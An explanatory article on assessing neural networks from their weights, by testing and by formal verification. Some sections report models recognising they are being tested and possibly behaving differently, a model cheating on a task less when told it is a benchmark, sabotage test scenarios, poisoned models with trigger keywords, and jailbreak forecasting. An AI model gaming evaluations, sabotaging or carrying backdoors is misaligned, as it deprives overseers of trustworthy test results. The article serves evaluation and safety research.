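# Evaluating neural networks without running them

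## What counts as evaluating a network without running it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures the error of each output, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce it. People who want to know what the trained network does usually test it, which here means running it on chosen or sampled inputs and drawing conclusions from the outputs.

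Besides test results, evidence about a network can come from its file, which completely describes the function it computes, and from the record developers usually have of the data, computing power and settings used in training. Methods that use these materials include mathematical proofs about a network's outputs, estimates of its average behaviour, and language models that read another network's parameters. Whether such a method avoids running the network is often less clear than its description suggests, and the methods vary a lot in the conclusions they can support.

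### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of arithmetic around them, and together the two determine what the network computes. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, and activations are the intermediate values, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that executes it, and the activations to the contents of memory during execution. Each weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so, as Olah points out, interpreting a weight requires knowing what both activations represent.

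The plainest architecture is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result, and repeats. With two intermediate ("hidden") layers the formula is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

The entries of a hidden layer are its neurons or units, their number is the layer's width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. (Many networks also add a constant, a bias, before applying φ. It changes little in what follows.)

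A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its file would hold six weights: the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) of the first matrix, and the row (1, 1) of the second. For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1, the first matrix gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. ReLU keeps the 1.5 and replaces the −0.5 with 0. The second matrix adds the two activations to give y = 1.5, which completes the forward pass.

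Large language models use a more elaborate architecture, the transformer, which Phuong and Hutter (2022) define exactly in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token's learned vector in an embedding matrix W_E, which has one for every token in the vocabulary, and usually adds information about the token's position. Each position in the text then has a vector, called the residual stream, that a series of blocks updates. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and both read from the stream and add their results back to it. After the last block, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model needs a forward pass for every token it writes.

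Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the current token, a head multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to get a query q. For each token t in the context it uses two further matrices to get a key k_t and a value v_t. Token t then receives the share

exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d),

where d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over the whole context. The head adds up the values in these proportions. The matrices behind q, k and v are weights, but the shares themselves are activations: they differ for every text, and no file stores them. This is one reason why methods that work on MLPs often don't carry over directly.

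### Degrees of running

"Without running the network" covers several different procedures, and it helps to go through them on the small example.

The most restrictive method is only to read the network's stored numbers. In a tiny network, a reader might note that there are six numbers, all of size 1, and that one is negative. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, set up a strict version of this at the Alan Turing Institute. They gave a large language model two small language models as plain-text files, allowed it no code, and asked which one had been poisoned during training.

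We can go a step further and multiply weight matrices together. In the example, the second matrix times the first is (2, 0), which suggests y = 2x₁. That is correct when both ReLUs receive positive numbers and wrong otherwise. For the input above, it gives 1 when the network gives 1.5. This kind of shortcut fails because of the nonlinear steps, and it can be very informative where there are none. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with all its blocks removed. The product W_U W_E is then a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, the score of the second as a continuation of the first ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). Similar products describe which tokens an attention head attends to and what it copies from them. But the paper deals mainly with models that have at most two layers and no MLPs, and it reports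 much less success with MLP layers.

One can also push a whole set or distribution of inputs through the layers. The calculation starts with a description such as "x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1" or "x₁ and x₂ follow a normal distribution", and each layer's arithmetic turns a description of its inputs into a description of its outputs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, presents such a method for average outputs and describes it as working "without running the model even once". The method goes through the layers in the same order as a forward pass, but doesn't use any particular input.

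Collecting activations, by contrast, requires running the model on real inputs, such as texts or images, and recording what happens inside. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes this need for inputs as the basic limit of most interpretability tools, because they may miss a behaviour that appears only on an unknown input. Ordinary testing also requires real inputs but looks only at the outputs.

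Here a method counts as running the network if it computes the activations or outputs for a concrete input, no matter who or what does the arithmetic. Reading weights, multiplying matrices and propagating sets or distributions therefore don't count as running it, but collecting activations and testing do. A forward pass also counts if something other than the usual code carries it out. In part of their work, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to carry out the forward pass of a tiny transformer from its weights, with five calls to the language model per pass and ordinary code for the nonlinear steps. This counts as running the transformer because the procedure computes its output for a given input.

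The line between running a network and not running it isn't perfectly sharp. The table W_U W_E is also a list of the stripped-down model's outputs for every possible single token, and a set of inputs with only one member is just an input. These cases matter little in practice. The methods differ in whether their evidence depends on somebody's choice of examples, and a table of all the outputs doesn't depend on that choice.

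Evaluating a network from its training record also requires no new run. A loss curve summarises many forward passes, but the developer already ran them during training for another purpose.

Interpretability audits use a model's internal workings as evidence about its behaviour or aims, and they can combine analysing the network with running it. An auditor may start from the weights, collect activations on a few thousand texts, form a hypothesis and then test it with new prompts. It isn't always clear from reports which steps involved running the model. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could "natively" read the weights of other networks. Goworek and colleagues relay an objection from one critic, Matthew Honnibal, that only three of the experiments worked from raw weights alone, while all those on language models used Python code and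 some used forward passes. In their own follow-up, they let two language models analyse the weights of a game-playing network with code but told them not to execute any of its layers on inputs. No technical barrier enforced this instruction, but another AI agent checked afterwards that neither model had broken it. To check the resulting descriptions, the researchers did have to run the network, comparing the descriptions with its actual moves in 49,189 game positions.

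### Access to the model

How much of a model an evaluator can see is separate from whether the evaluator runs it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and examine outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the probability of each token. Outside-the-box access provides materials other than the model itself, such as training data, code, settings and the developer's own test results. Most of what an evaluator could establish without running a model requires the weights or these materials, and outside evaluators of commercial models often get neither.

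This has become a practical question because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They argue for more access mainly because it should reduce false negatives, where an evaluation misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

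*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, partly because the results of black-box tests necessarily reflect how the system behaves in practice. That seems right for the inputs the auditor tried, provided that the audited system is the one in use. A conclusion drawn from the weights alone can be wrong about behaviour because it hasn't been checked against what the system does.

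Having the weights may not help, either. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patient records, planted a known relationship in most of them, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. With a calculation tool, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well when the tool offered only the network's predictions as when it also offered the weights. Without tools, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. In its failed replies, it mentioned a numerical sweep that it could not carry out, so even this "reading" condition was partly an attempt to run the network by hand. However, these networks had at most 20 numerical inputs, and a few thousand well-chosen queries cover that space fairly well. A language model can take any text as input, so the result is weak evidence that black-box access would be enough to evaluate one.

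### Static and dynamic analysis of software

Computer scientists have long made a similar distinction for ordinary programs. Static analysis examines the code and reasons about all the ways it might execute, while dynamic analysis executes the code and observes what happens. Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, explains that static analysis is typically sound, meaning that its conclusions hold for every input, but conservative. For example, it may establish only that a function returns some number when the function in fact returns an absolute value. Dynamic analysis is precise about the executions it observed, but its results may not generalise to others.

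A small program in Gupta's *Generating Test Data for Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* shows how easily observed runs can suggest a false rule. Its two if-statements assign values to a, b, c and d. Two test inputs are enough to execute every line and take every branch, and in both runs a·b equals c·d (12 = 12 and 9 = 9). But an input that combines a branch from one run with a branch from the other gives a·b = 9 and c·d = 6. The ReLUs in the example network behave much like Gupta's if-statements. The input (1, 0) switches both on and gives y = 2, while (−1, 0) switches both off and gives y = 0. Both results fit the guess y = 2·ReLU(x₁), but the forward pass for (0.5, 1) refutes it. Two ReLUs have only four on/off combinations, but a network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ.

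Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* distinguishes testing, which covers a subset of a program's possible executions and so can miss errors, from sound static methods, which cover a superset. If the superset contains no errors, neither does the program. However, a static method can raise false alarms, because some errors in the superset may be in executions that the program never reaches. Ernst's lecture slides *Static and dynamic analysis* (2018) describe static analysis as a way to "run" a program over an abstract state, which is also a fair description of passing a set of inputs through a network's layers.

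The comparison with static program analysis has limits. For programs in general, questions about all executions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. A forward pass is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so for networks the obstacle is mostly the amount of computation required. More importantly, software engineers associate "static" with "sound", but many methods that avoid running a network aren't sound. A language model that reads weights can be wrong. ARC's accuracy guarantee concerns the average over randomly initialised networks and doesn't bound the error for any particular one.

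### Four kinds of claim

Methods also differ in the kind of result they give when they succeed. In the table below, f is the network, S is a set of inputs, and D is a probability distribution over inputs. Every statement in the last column is true of the example network. Where a statement needs a distribution, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables.

| Claim | General form | For the example network |
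|---|---|---|
| Every input | For all x in S, f(x) has property P | y is never negative |
| Average | The mean of f(x) over D lies in a stated range | The mean of y is between 1 and 1.2 |
| Rare event | Under D, f(x) lands in a bad region with probability at most δ | y exceeds 10 less than once in a million draws |
| Ability or hidden behaviour | Some input brings out behaviour B, or no input does | x₂ affects y for some inputs, though never when x₁ is larger than \|x₂\| |

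A claim about every input in S is the strongest of these when it is available. If a property holds throughout S, the probability of a violation is zero for any distribution confined to S. A zero probability under one such distribution does not show that the property holds throughout S. A model that fails on one request in a million has a nearly perfect average, but at a hundred million requests a day it fails about a hundred times daily. A bound on that failure rate is more useful than the average, but it holds only for the distribution D. It does not protect against a person who searches for bad inputs or a change in how people use the model.

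A single run can show that a network has an ability or hidden behaviour, but showing that it lacks one requires something like an every-input claim over all possible prompts. There is usually also no specification, meaning a precise statement of what would count as, say, deceiving the user. Casper and colleagues add that further training can bring out abilities dormant in the original model. If a model's weights are public, a claim of absence may therefore have to cover modified versions as well.

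Detecting that a model hides something is also different from identifying what it hides. In the poisoning experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, the attack made the model write gibberish after a certain keyword. In all ten runs, GPT-6 Astra picked out the model that had been poisoned from the start of training, because the embeddings of a few rare tokens showed unexpected signs of training. Astra identified those tokens as the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they were more likely a by-product of the gibberish. Astra did not find the keyword in any run.

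## How much does testing establish, and where does it fall short?

Most of what people know about the behaviour of large language models comes from testing, so any method that avoids running a network has to compete with it. Testing works on a network with six weights and on the largest language models. The evaluator needs no theory of how the network works and often no access to its weights. A test also measures what the model does, which is what people care about.

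*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows how much testing can establish with black-box access. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts from a public collection of chats to 15 models from four companies and had another model judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which language models stage test scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may mostly detect common, ordinary failures, and not the rare serious ones that Petri targets.

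OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations lists three claims that tests typically address: that a model can do something, that a safeguard resists an attack, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. For a safeguard, the evidence is a lack of failures, and the evaluator has to decide how strongly that supports the claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is then (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

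(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

If a network passes N independent, randomly drawn tests without a failure, the statisticians' rule of three gives 3/N as an upper bound on its true failure rate, with about 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, the network would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

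After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, which would allow 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The trials are also consistent with a failure rate of zero. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that 100,000 conversations give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003%.

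If a model never fails in testing, the upper limit on its failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion trials without a failure. Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. An estimate based on K observed failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√K, so getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the model fails once in a million uses, that means about 100 million trials. This is one reason researchers try to estimate the probability of rare events from the weights.

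The rule uses only the count. An evaluator who has other reasons to expect few failures could reasonably conclude more from the same clean record, but those reasons have to come from outside the test.

The limit also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. The trials must be independent, and 10,000 prompts built from 50 templates may provide little more evidence than 50 independent prompts. The grader must detect failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. Finally, the test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use.

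### Do test inputs resemble real use?

In many safety tests, evaluators deliberately violate this last assumption by choosing difficult or adversarial prompts, since they might otherwise see no failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead used real conversations with an earlier model in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic after release.

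The simulation's predictions generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates of misbehavior. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the only model for which predictions were fixed in advance, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

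The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. Although the simulation used real prompts, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about twenty times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and much less to changes in what users asked. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of the simulated rate, and the rule of three does not account for this kind of error.

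Outside evaluators rarely have recent user conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with public chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were still within about a factor of three of the real rates. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger in categories of failure connected with agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps, than in other categories. Old chats contain little agentic work, and a rare failure in such work could do a lot of damage.

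### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

An evaluator can estimate how likely each input is to produce unwanted behaviour, as well as recording a pass or a fail. Language models usually sample their words at random from the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt might produce 999 refusals and one set of harmful instructions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour that query's elicitation probability. They point out that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They propose using the riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst queries in a much larger set will be.

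The method first converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to only the ten highest scores, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line in that range. Extending the line gives a prediction for rarer queries.

As an invented example, suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore succeed about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 50.

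Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the single worst query were less reliable. Across all test sizes, their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

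This is a good reply to the objection that a test with no failures tells us nothing about rarer ones, but it has limits. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of queries are still extrapolations. Jones and colleagues also kept the distribution of queries fixed, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. Most of their forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little computation for anyone who can see token probabilities, but judging whole answers took at least 100 samples per query.

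The method also works only if the small test contains warning signs. If a model misbehaves only after a secret keyword, ordinary queries may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and a line fitted to the ten highest won't reveal the keyword. Evaluators can instead search directly for inputs that cause failures, but as Jones and colleagues note, they may find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

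### Models that suspect a test

A model is a fixed function, so it responds to a test input just as it would to the same input in use. But test inputs often contain clues that they are tests, and a language model can respond to those clues. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be under test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, used two methods to measure models' awareness of being tested (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). They searched the models' reasoning and answers for unprompted mentions of a test, and they asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. In the main scenarios, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and could sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test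 in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

Some later figures are much higher. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The tests and methods differ, so these numbers don't show a trend. Other developers' models have the same ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness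 to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

In its safety report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic says that an earlier model, Mythos 5, showed evaluation awareness and reasoned about being graded at significant rates. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

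By the rule of three, 10,000 clean trials put the upper limit on a model's failure rate at 0.03%. In a bad case, which nobody has shown to apply to Mythos 5.2, the model would always behave well when it considered that it might be in a test. If it considered this in 96% of the trials, only the other 400 would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to 0.75%. Even that limit assumes that those 400 trials resemble real use.

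### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The 96% figure is how often the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in one or acted differently as a result, or how often it has the same thought in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that an unusual, high-stakes task might make a model suspicious in real use as well as in tests. If the model is equally suspicious in both, the test can still represent real behaviour reasonably well.

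To show that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, researchers have to compare tests with real use, or vary the model's suspicion while keeping the task the same. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did both at OpenAI. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

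*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found a large effect in the more worrying direction. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one line in one environment. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

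Other experiments are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects from similar changes in models with public weights. The direction of the effect can vary too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The evidence supports a real effect in some models and settings, but evaluators can't correct a test score for it unless they know its size and direction in that case.

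If a model's output doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers, trained on the activations of six models, could tell test prompts from real ones at least moderately well in every model. So a model's activations may reflect the difference even when its output doesn't mention it.

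Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, models showed evaluation awareness about as often as in real traffic. Souly and colleagues built a realistic copy of a coding tool, and on ordinary coding tasks the best model could tell transcripts from the copy apart from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to distinguish from real use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they caution that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident that it would not be caught.

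Developers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) on one such experiment. When Anthropic's researchers inhibited one internal signal associated with testing, the model mentioned evaluation less often and misbehaved moderately more. This is some evidence that its ordinary test results were too favourable, although intervening on activations may also change behaviour in other ways.

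## What can be proved about every input?

A model could pass any number of tests and still behave badly on inputs that don't look like tests. A proof that covers every input the model might receive avoids this problem because nobody has to choose which inputs to try. Researchers can already prove statements about every input in some range, but so far mostly for small neural networks, and the range is usually a small region of the possible inputs.

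Formal verification starts from a specification, which consists of a set S of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in S. A program called a verifier searches for a proof that the condition holds throughout S, or for a counterexample, an input in S whose output violates the condition. If it finds neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the condition holds, and complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof whenever the condition holds.

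The most common condition is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel value.

### Bounding the example network

Suppose we want to prove that the output of the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, track only the smallest and largest value each number can take. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into 0 to 2, and adding them gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but doesn't answer the question. The output y could reach 4 only if both hidden units equaled 2, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds ignore such connections between units, and in deep networks the resulting error tends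 to grow from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps some of these connections by bounding each unit with a formula instead of two numbers. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Substituting this for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

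The two x₂ terms cancel, which can't happen with intervals. But 3 is still more than 2.5.

ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, so any of these lines can serve as a lower bound. Setting α = 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2, while setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The best slope depends on the network and the question, so good verifiers search for it.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. We first split on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If it is negative or zero, the first unit is off, so y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and intervals show that y ≤ 2. If it is positive, the first unit passes its input through unchanged. Relaxing only the second unit then gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which can still be as large as 3, so we split this case again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. With both units on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2. With only the first on, y = x₁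 + x₂ ≤ 2. Every case now has the bound 2, which proves that y never exceeds 2.5. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so 2 is the exact maximum.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. If we cut the range of x₂ into strips of width w, interval bounds alone give y ≤ 2 + w in each strip, and four strips of width 0.5 are enough for the proof. This works well with two inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

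### How α,β-CROWN combines relaxation and splitting

The most successful verifier in recent years is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, in 2025 and 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the team's description of how it works.

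The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a linear bound until it has a formula in the inputs alone, like x₁ + 2 above. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, which it tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, it picks a ReLU that could be either on or off and bounds the two cases separately.

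Each branch now has an extra condition, such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, which a bound over the whole box would ignore. The β part uses this condition to tighten the bound. In this branch −(x₁ − x₂) is never negative, so adding β times it to an upper bound on y keeps the bound valid there for any β ≥ 0. The program chooses the β that gives the tightest bound. A graphics processor can do this for many branches at once, without calling a general-purpose optimiser for each. The program also adds cutting planes, which are linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations of units. It discards a branch once the bound proves the required property there, and the proof is finished when no branches are left.

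### How the number of cases grows

A ReLU whose input range doesn't include zero is always on or always off, so it needs no split. Each of the other ReLUs can double the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early verifier and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLUs, which have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations. One condition to verify is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold.

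Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size, and none exists unless P = NP. The problem is this hard because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. With one unit per clause, and two per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, the puzzle becomes a verification problem. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that there are no counterexamples shows that the puzzle has no solution.

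This result concerns the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all of them. Difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function, as well as on the function itself. One benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to rewrite networks so that they compute the same function but have more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same true statement harder to prove. Proofs that use an understanding of the network's mechanism might avoid some of the case-splitting.

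### What verifiers can solve

Early attempts on the ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

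| Networks | Weights | Inputs covered by each problem | Proved | Counter-example | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A ring of possible flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A box in a 30-number representation of sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
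| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to every pixel value | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between 1 and 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't decide the outcome, since the largest network had no undecided problems and much smaller transformers had many. The rows also aren't equally difficult samples, because the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed images that a simple verifier could already handle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the main track's 24 benchmarks, so the 94% figure may somewhat overstate its performance.

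The regions are often tiny. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot's vision network keeps the right label when its camera moves by distances on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. For larger regions, developers usually have to train the network to be easy to verify, which makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel value could change by 2/255, the best network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. For changes of 8/255, the best network classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35.5%. Across six networks with 10,000 problems each, 5% of the problems were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

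These percentages are themselves estimates from a sample. Each proof covers a region around one test image, and an evaluator still needs statistics to predict how many new images would have such a proof. (Learning theory has proofs about average error on new data, but they don't cover every input.)

The competition also allows a direct comparison with testing, which some entrants rely on. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, searches for violations, and may report that a condition holds if it finds none. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the tools under two standards for accepting counterexamples. Under the more lenient one, SobolBox gave 1,057 correct answers and 437 wrong ones, mostly false reports that a condition held.

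SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in 2026, does much better by using the network's gradients to guide its search for counterexamples. On the sentence classifiers, it found all 662 violations. But it could prove only 161 of the 418 true statements, and a user with only this tool wouldn't know whether the other 257 were true. On these small networks, testing that used the weights was enough to find the failures, but the more sophisticated verifiers were needed to show that there were no others.

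### Transformers and language

Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies activations by each other and divides by a sum of exponentials. Even a simple product can make the bounds loose. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as independent gives −1 to 1.

The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers, compared with dozens in a large language model, and their designers replaced a standard component, layer normalisation, with one that is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Nobody produced a counterexample for any of the problems, but this is weak evidence that ACT was right, because the designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on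 other benchmarks.

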